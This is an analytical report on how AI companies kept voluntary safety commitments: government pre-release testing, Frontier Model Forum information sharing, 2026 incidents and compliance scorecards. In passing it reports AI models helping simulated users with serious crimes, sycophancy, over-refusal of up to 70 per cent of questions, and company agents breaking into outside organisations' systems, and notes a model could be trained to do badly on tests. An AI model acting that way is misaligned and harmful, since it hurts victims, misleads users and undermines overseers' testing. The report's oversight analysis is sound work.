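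In these cases, the government changed the terms of a release before it had finished designing the voluntary scheme, and no joint commitment gave it that role. The companies may have complied because the administration could hurt them in other ways. Earlier in 2026, it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

CBS News reported on 3 August that the framework was finished (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but it was still secret in September. Neither companies nor the government have to disclose the results of a review or even which companies took part, so it is impossible to compile a full list of participants.

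OpenAI has confirmed that it submitted Astra for government review. Sam Altman told Axios that the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, and he called the process productive. This is good evidence that a government saw the model before release, but it doesn't show how long officials had, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything. If a company released a model on schedule despite a serious warning from officials, this kind of disclosure would not reveal it.

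The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials have reason to keep details of the cyber tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. But they could publish the length of each review, the names of participants and the procedure for handling a bad result without revealing any test questions.

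### Britain's access in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The institute already lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, an important model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says Anthropic declined to submit it. The institute was less critical in its own letter, writing that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. It is uncertain how much choice Anthropic had, given the earlier American restriction on foreign access. The institute also wrote in the letter that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

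The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he described working for weeks with the US government and the companies to "retain access" to models before release. But he warned in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

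The access promised at Bletchley thus depended on a second government's permission as well as on the companies. To keep its word to the UK institute, a company might have had to defy a request from its own government.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the promise to report

The White House signatories promised a system card with each significant new release. Outsiders can rarely see a company's safety tests, so the card is often the only evidence that the company ran them.

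Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The company advertised the model as leading a popular ranking by a significant margin. By that account, the model was ahead of the industry frontier, so the 2023 commitments covered it under any reading of their scope clause. Google said the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available.

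Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Critics called the card sparse and noted that people had already been using the model for weeks. Google published a fuller version in late April.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI and first reported by TIME. They asked Google for three undertakings:

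- to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models;
- to say which governments and other outsiders test each model, and when.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK institute and other outside testers.

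Google's reply addressed whether outsiders had tested the model, but the letter had also asked when. An outside test in May could not have affected a release in March. Calling the model "experimental" is also a weak defence, because a publicly available model can do the same harm under that label. Google's best argument is that the Seoul text sets no deadline for public reports. The White House text helps Google less, because it calls for a report on each significant new release, and a report published three weeks later cannot help anyone decide whether to use the model at launch.

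Other companies had similar lapses in the same year.

| Release | Date in 2025 | System or model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April | 5 April | None |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | None at release | OpenAI planned no separate card |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

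OpenAI said it did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model. That reason holds only if the frontier in the 2023 scope clause moves with each release, since GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4. xAI had the longest delay, but it had signed neither version of the White House commitments, so only the looser Seoul promise on transparency applied to it. Meta published its card on time but gave few results for the most dangerous abilities, which can leave readers unable to tell how thoroughly the company tested for them.

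### How the latest releases compare

The parliamentarians asked for the names of outside testers and the dates of their testing, which is a useful standard for judging the models of late 2026. "Not confirmed" in the table means only that no public confirmation is known, because the American scheme allows companies to take part in secret.

| Model | Test by the UK institute | Review by the US government |
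|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Before release | Before release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes, but possibly only after release | Not confirmed |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | No access at release | Not confirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Under way in October, before wider release | Not confirmed |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the clearest record of any single model. Google did better with Argon than with Gemini 2.5 Pro in one respect, because a British minister confirmed that the institute was testing Argon while access was still limited. xAI has an agreement with CAISI, but that doesn't show which models the company submitted.

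None of these tests gave the tester a formal right to stop the release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed compulsory testing, but their proposals don't bind them in the meantime. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, suggests that the most capable models should have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the model, and the developer could release it without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

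Khan points out that OpenAI's version would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to test their models. If companies released models faster than CAISI could test them, some would reach the public before their evaluations were finished. But an agency with the power to block releases could be slow or overcautious and keep a useful model from the people who need it, including those who defend computer networks.

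OpenAI's proposal would also require developers to publish the evaluators' findings and their own responses, so that outsiders could see whether a test led to any changes. OpenAI could publish the same information now for the government's review of Astra, unless the unpublished framework forbids it.

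## Sharing information about risks and incidents

A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model, or a new way around its safeguards, can warn its rivals, its government or the public. The agreements of 2023 and 2024 mention all three, but the companies promised each group something different.

| Agreement | Other companies | Governments | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | "Work toward" sharing risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | The same | A report with each significant new release |
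| Seoul, 2024 | "Work toward information sharing", with no subjects or recipients named | More detail than the public gets, "as appropriate" | How the company carries out its commitments, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets |

Companies promised to set up or join a forum, but the White House text says only that the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information. A company could therefore join one, share very little and still argue that it had kept its promise. The companies also promised bounties for outside reports of flaws, which bring information into a company but don't send any out.

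Neither text mentions incidents. If a model breaks into an outside organisation's systems, its developer has not promised to tell the victim, notify a government or publish an account by any particular date.

### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023, the same month as the first White House commitments. Its mandate included building secure ways to share safety information among companies, governments and others. The four companies said in a joint statement that October, published as OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), that they were developing a process for telling each other about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Some of the companies had already found capabilities relevant to national security.

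The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement 17 months later, in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent the previous year working with members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. It had also tried out briefings based on work that members were publishing anyway, such as Anthropic's research on jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards).

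The agreement covers three kinds of information.

| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, misleading inputs, tampering with training data |
| Threats to models | People trying to gain unauthorised access, their methods, and technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; autonomy |

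Only members of the Frontier Model Forum may receive information shared through its channel. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief the Forum published in May 2026, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed the Seoul commitments. The other 14 signatories, including xAI and Nvidia, which also signed the Accord, do not have access to the channel. The Forum plans to start sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

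The brief also lists nine permitted uses for the information, all for safety or security, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and detecting misuse. If OpenAI told Anthropic about a new hacking ability, Anthropic could use the warning to test its own models, but not to build the ability into a product. This rule should make companies more willing to share if they trust each other to follow it.

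The Forum calls the agreement voluntary and says it "enables" members to share information, which suggests that a member can keep a finding to itself.

The brief distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. The Forum thinks voluntary channels are better for near misses and early warnings. It also argues that companies will share less if taking part in a forum can trigger a legal duty to report. The concern is reasonable, but companies subject to such duties also have an interest in keeping them narrow.

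### What outsiders can learn about the channel

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had "successfully shared" the information covered by the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks. Members had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could have harmless or dangerous purposes. The May brief added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

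Neither document gives the number of exchanges, describes a particular case or names a company that changed a model as a result. The claims are plausible, but they come from the body that runs the channel, and outsiders cannot check them.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published jailbreak can help attackers until every affected company has fixed it. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), it proposed three tiers for sharing the results of biological safety tests, to balance the benefits of transparency against the danger of spreading harmful information.

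### Known exchanges between companies

In the best-documented exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models in June and early July 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results. OpenAI (2025) published its own report on the same day, 27 August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on the market. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

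Anthropic's most labour-intensive test used an automated tester built on Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models, which Claude Opus 4 then scored. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with serious crimes, including terrorist attacks, more readily than o3 or the other companies' models did, and a simple request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with or praise for the user. Using Claude as both tester and judge could have favoured Claude models, although the judge rarely had information identifying the model it was scoring.

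OpenAI found weaknesses in Anthropic's models too. The models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models invent facts, they declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

The exercise came too late to affect the release of any of these models. Bowman and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings broadly matched its existing research priorities. It also cited improvements in GPT-5, which it had released before the reports came out, and credited a new training technique with part of the progress on misuse, so it's hard to tell whether Anthropic's tests changed anything. The exercise did show that two rivals could publish unflattering results about each other's models. The companies exchanged the results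 before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information about "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which can cheaply reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities. The companies wanted to detect Chinese competitors that distilled their models in breach of the terms of service.

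Bloomberg's account relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the number of attempts the companies detected or stopped is unknown. This work has a safety rationale, because a copied model might lack the original's safeguards. But all three companies also lose business to cheap copies, so their cooperation is weak evidence of whether they would share a warning that helped only their rivals.

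In the third and vaguest case, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reported that a spokesperson traced the talks to July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body. Hassabis suggested federal oversight for the body and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

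By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to go ahead with a joint AI safety body without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026). Its launch is unconfirmed.

Lehane gave no details of what the cooperation covered, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reported that the companies had not published a joint text or said whether they would exchange test results. The talks led to a plan for a new institution, but there is no public evidence that they led to a warning about any particular risk.

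The Accord created another setting for such talks. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that these meetings could be the most important part of the Accord if they ease concerns about competition law. They bring in xAI and Nvidia but leave out Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum.

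### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. All four belong to the Forum, and its sharing agreement was more than a year old by then.

The table lists the dates of the steps in each case, from the event to its public disclosure. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and those for Anthropic's first three cases come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). "Not confirmed" means no date is known for a step, though the company may have taken it.

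| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | Notice to those affected | Notice to a government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face knew of the attack by 16 July | EU authorities, date not confirmed | By Hugging Face on 16 July, and by OpenAI later that month |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | September | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | By 30 September |
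| Anthropic, first three cases | In tests dating back to April | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | By 10 September |
| Meta | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | By 6 August |
| Google | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | By 28 October |

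CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* gives the September date for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* says Anthropic, Meta and Google made their disclosures soon after OpenAI's in July.

Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A promise to share information would not have produced an earlier warning from OpenAI, because the company didn't yet know what had happened. To warn others sooner, it would have needed better monitoring of its agents.

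Anthropic's cases are harder to judge. The earliest may have gone undisclosed for about three months. If Anthropic knew about it in the spring, a warning through the Forum might have led OpenAI to check its own test environments before July. If Anthropic discovered it only when reviewing old records, it had nothing to share before that review. The known dates don't show which happened, and the table would not include a private warning through the Forum.

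The Forum's agreement also fits these incidents poorly because it defines threats as attacks on models, and here the models carried out the attacks. A company could still have shared a warning under the category "capability of concern", which includes hacking and autonomy. But only other members would have received the warning, and Hugging Face was not a member.

Mandatory reporting did not fill the gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims of the incidents and government testers. Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The investigations that followed were voluntary, and GovAI says their limited scope left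 important questions unanswered.

None of these companies clearly broke a joint promise on disclosure, because their joint promises did not cover incidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations since July, which goes beyond anything in the 2023 or 2024 commitments.

On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a partial remedy. Interested countries would run a small, voluntary pilot, starting with a common set of incident categories, and then work out how to exchange reports securely. He compared it with aviation, where airlines and regulators study near misses as well as accidents. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that information about the safety of frontier models currently comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures.

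### Why companies keep information to themselves

The Frontier Model Forum says that fear of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability discourages sharing. An account of an incident can become evidence in a lawsuit or an investigation. After the Medicare breach, Australian leaders said they were considering "law enforcement and legislative responses", CNA reported. A company that expects this reaction may want its lawyers to approve every sentence of its account before sharing it with anyone.

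Rivalry particularly discourages warnings about capabilities, because a company that tells its competitors a new model can find unknown software flaws also reveals how far its research has got. Companies are also reluctant to share information because they are unsure what competition law allows. Two US senators have proposed a bill to protect exchanges about loss of control and about cyber and biological threats. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* says lawmakers have included the proposal in an annual defence bill.

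Security is a good reason to delay publishing the details of a flaw, but a much weaker reason not to tell an organisation that somebody's model has been inside its systems, because the organisation needs to know to protect itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how these drawbacks can stop companies from sharing information voluntarily. Suppose six companies each find one flaw a year that affects all of them. A company that shares a flaw loses 2 points, from legal risk and lost advantage, and each of the other five gains 1 point.

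- If all six share, each gains 5 points from the others and pays 2, for a net gain of 3.
- If one company stays silent while the rest share, it gains 5 and pays nothing.
- If all six stay silent, each gets 0.

Every company does best by staying silent, whatever the others do. The threat of retaliation works less well here than in the earlier example of two racing companies, because the others can't tell a company that hides a flaw from one that found nothing.

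The Forum's confidentiality and its limits on how shared information is used can reduce what a company loses by sharing. If that loss fell from 2 points to half a point, the company would still do slightly better by staying silent, but goodwill or a wish to be trusted next time might be enough to make it share. Publicity could increase the loss again, so a channel like this may work better in private.

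The same privacy makes it hard for the public to tell whether sharing has failed. Nothing visible happens if a member warns the others about a jailbreak and they fix it in time, or if members have stopped using the channel and no attacker has yet found the flaw. The Forum could help the public tell these cases apart by publishing how many warnings members exchanged in each category, how many companies contributed and how long they took to share a finding. These figures would not help an attacker exploit a flaw.

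## Studies that score companies against their promises

Several groups have scored companies on a whole set of promises. Wang and colleagues made the fullest attempt, covering all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. Using the companies' own publications, they could confirm that the companies had kept a little over half of their promises.

### From eight promises to thirty indicators

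The White House text doesn't define what satisfies a commitment, so the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 narrower indicators, each taken from a phrase in the original. The commitment on public reporting, for example, became seven indicators, and the one on outside reports of flaws became two. Each company got a 1 or a 0 on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

A company earned a point if something it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers searched blog posts, model cards, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

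For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. OpenAI's was o1, but Google's was Gemini 1.0, which was a year old by then. Microsoft's was its own Phi-4, although it also sold OpenAI's models.

Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6 per cent). All four then settled the other 117 together. The paper describes the initial agreement as substantial, but two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. The disagreements averaged about seven per company, so a gap of one or two indicators between companies means little.

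A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators it met. Commitments with more indicators therefore count for more, and public reporting counts over twice as much as model-weight security. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would be 48 per cent, according to a table in the longer preprint by Wang and colleagues, and Microsoft would overtake Google.

### One promise from text to score

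The commitment on model weights includes a promise to limit access "to those whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company had to say that it restricts access to the weights, not just to data or code. The longer preprint gives a reason for every score, including these five.

| Company | What it had published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It built a service that controls internal access to sensitive resources, including model weights | 1 |
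| Google | Its access controls admit only staff with a business need | 1 |
| Anthropic | Its policy discusses access-management tools, but not access to weights specifically | 0 |
| Cohere | Only employees who need them for their role can reach cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools | 0 |
| Inflection | It restricts access to data and code | 0 |

OpenAI's point was worth a third of the available score for weight security and 3.3 percentage points of its overall score. The company also earned the point for a secure environment but not the one for detecting insider threats, so it scored 67 per cent for weight security.

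The criterion is clear enough, but applying it took some judgement. The reason given for Google's point doesn't mention weights, and Google's statement looks much like the one for which Cohere got no point. Other indicators have similar problems. Cohere got the point for reporting its model's limitations because it listed the languages the model supports, while OpenAI didn't get that point even though its o1 system card described several safety problems.

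### Results by company

| Company | Signed | Indicators met (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43% |
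| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13% |

The average company score differs between versions of the paper by Wang and colleagues. The published conference paper gives 53.3 per cent in its results and 54 per cent in its abstract, although the company scores it lists average 52.5 per cent. The abstract on the journal's website gives 52 per cent, and the revised preprint gives 53 per cent. The gap between 52 and 54 per cent is about ten of the 480 scores, too small to change anything important.

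The average depends much more on which companies are included. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. Several of the later signatories were mainly in other businesses. The researchers scored Scale AI on Donovan, a tool for military and intelligence planning, and Palantir on a software platform. Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to how the leading developers did.

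The researchers thought the first group's high scores were more likely due to business practices that already fitted the commitments than to extra time to publish, since both 2023 groups had had more than 15 months. If the practices already fitted, the scores don't show that signing changed what those companies did.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum also scored higher, averaging 74.4 per cent against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because members got two points for belonging to a forum in which companies share information about risks. Those points account for up to 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. But the members signed their information-sharing agreement only in March 2025, after the study's cut-off. They may have exchanged warnings before that, but membership alone doesn't prove that they did.

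### Results by commitment

These averages come from the longer preprint and can differ slightly from the conference paper.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking of AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 50% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for public benefit | 3 | 35% |
| Outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
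| Protection of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The top result is partly an artefact of the scoring. Half the companies made no audio or image models to watermark and received the points by default. This raised a company's total by up to four points, as many as Apple earned in the whole study. But the eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9 per cent, so the industry seems to have done fairly well on this promise.

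The score for outside reports of flaws is too low for a different reason. The study scored the two ways of keeping this promise, starting a new bounty or adding AI systems to an existing one, as separate indicators. Google, Meta, Amazon and Adobe had each added AI systems to an existing programme, as the text allows, and got 50 per cent. If either option had been enough, eight of the sixteen companies would have kept the promise in full, and the average score would have been 50 per cent.

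Every company met the indicator on reporting what its models can do, but none met the one on helping citizens understand AI. Reporting capabilities also helps companies sell their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the US government, which they did through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without disclosing it and score the same on them as a company that had done nothing. IBM, for instance, got no points for model weight security. It sells security services to other businesses but didn't clearly say whether it protected its own Granite models in the same way.

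Scores can also be too high. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if the company did something else that undermined them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also left out news reports, so OpenAI's full marks for red-teaming don't reflect the account of it rushing its GPT-4o tests into one week.

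The scores therefore measure how much of each promise an outsider could confirm from the company's own words. A company's actual compliance could be higher or lower than its score. The scores are still useful because the White House presented the commitments as a way to earn public trust.

Some companies claimed more than the evidence supported. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty without saying whether the programme covered its AI systems.

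Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report, for example six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment. They cite a web page where Anthropic already lists its promises alongside its actions. They also want promises tailored to each company's role, because a promise to protect model weights is irrelevant to a company that builds no models. Publishing reports would make readers much less likely to mistake a company's silence for compliance, though they would still have to trust the company's description of what it did.

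### The security of model weights

The lowest-scoring commitment is securing model weights, which any limit on capabilities depends on. A company that decides a model is too dangerous to release still has its weights, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. The thief could also train the model further so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the company could not recall the copy. Restricted releases such as those of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra also depend on keeping the weights secure.

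Only five companies earned any points for weight security.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| To store and use weights in a secure environment | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| To run a programme that detects insider threats | Anthropic |
| To limit access to staff who need it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent, the figure in the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9 per cent, which would be eleven points. The difference is probably due to Palantir, which has a zero in the summary of results but gets all three points by default in the longer preprint's detailed scores because it doesn't develop frontier models. Without that default, eleven companies had zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

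Those eleven zeros cover different situations. Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI had already published the weights of the models they were scored on, so those weights no longer needed protecting. They still had a duty to guard the weights of their next models until release, and the study found no public evidence that they did. Adobe and Apple kept their models' weights private, so their silence is more concerning.

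A company has good reason not to publish where its weights are, who can reach them and what sets off an alarm, because attackers could use that information. But it can confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how to evade it. Anthropic had said publicly that it was introducing controls that require two people to approve an action, which probably doesn't help a thief much. As the researchers note, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could have disclosed more than they did.

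Almost every safety framework that METR reviewed in December 2025 covered the protection of model weights, including those of Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, which had all scored zero on it in the earlier study. These companies might still not earn full marks, because a framework can describe protection that a company only plans to have, and Meta got no credit for saying that it intended to detect insider threats. Anthropic went further by announcing ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 that include protection against theft of the weights, but the public had to rely on the company's word that they were in place.

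### Earlier reviews and the Seoul trackers

In July 2024, a year after the first White House round, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her review, the companies had taken steps on red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but she found less evidence of progress on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reporting.

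Her findings mostly agree with the later study, although she relied on companies' answers to a journalist. The exception is public reporting, which had the second-highest score of the eight commitments in the later study. That may be because of the documents companies published in the second half of 2024, or because the scoring was generous and gave a point for any list of prohibited uses.

Transformer had reported that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, and Wang and colleagues also found no evidence of such tests at either company. The two reviews used different methods, so their agreement on this specific gap makes a careless reading of the documents a less likely explanation, though both could have missed an unpublished test.

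The Seoul commitments required companies to publish a framework, so trackers can count publishing nothing as a failure. Their results still depend on how strict they are. The Midas Project counted ten signatories as falling short, treating a company with one part missing the same as one that had published nothing, while METR gives credit for each part a company has finished. The Midas Project's approach is better for judging whether companies kept the whole promise, and METR's is better for tracking progress.

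### Ratings of safety frameworks

Neither tracker measures how good a framework is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, rates twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from established risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

Companies did badly by this standard. The study found that a company could score three times the median by adopting all its peers' best practices, so the median can't be above about a third of the maximum score.

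A low rating doesn't prove a broken promise, because the Seoul text did not require companies to match the nuclear industry. A company could briefly cover everything required by that text and still get a poor rating. A company could also score well with an excellent framework that it ignored, because the study rates the framework's written content.

Whether the high standard is fair depends on what a framework is for. The study argues that people may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other high-risk industries, and that legislation now refers to these documents. But aviation and nuclear power built their methods on decades of operating experience, which AI companies lack. This lack of experience is a fair objection to criteria that require precise risk estimates, but not to criteria about who is responsible for a decision.

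### The Future of Life Institute's index

The newest and broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July. Its reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66 points (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C), on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

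The two-page summary from the Future of Life Institute gives the grades in each area.

| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | None |

Existential safety, which concerns the risk that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, was the weakest area by far. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst possible grades in this area in the previous edition.

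The index doesn't test compliance with any one agreement. DeepSeek signed neither the White House nor the Seoul text, so its F can't show that it broke either. The reviewers also raised the companies' turn towards military uses of AI as an emerging harm, though neither text limits such uses. eWeek adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

According to Axios, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. This is consistent with the changes in the companies' own documents, though some of those changes go much further than others.

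The institute campaigns for stronger limits on AI, and its priorities clearly affect what it measures and may lower the grades. A reader who thinks existential risk is remote could leave that area out, which would improve the leading companies' results. But the best grade for risk assessment, which also matters for more ordinary dangers, was only a C+.

### Why the results differ

| Review | Latest evidence | Companies | Standard | Main result |
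|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | July 2024 | 7 asked, 6 replied | White House commitments | More progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing and reporting |
| Wang and colleagues | December 2024 | 16 | White House commitments, as 30 indicators | Average of 53% |
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | 16 | Every component of the Seoul text | 10 had not fulfilled it |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | 2025 | 12 | 65 criteria from risk management | Median of no more than about a third |
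| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | 9 | 37 indicators in six areas | No grade above C+ |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take the top three places in both the study by Wang and colleagues and the 2026 index. Because the two use such different methods, the companies' lead is probably not the result of one set of criteria. However, all three publish a lot, which helps under either method.

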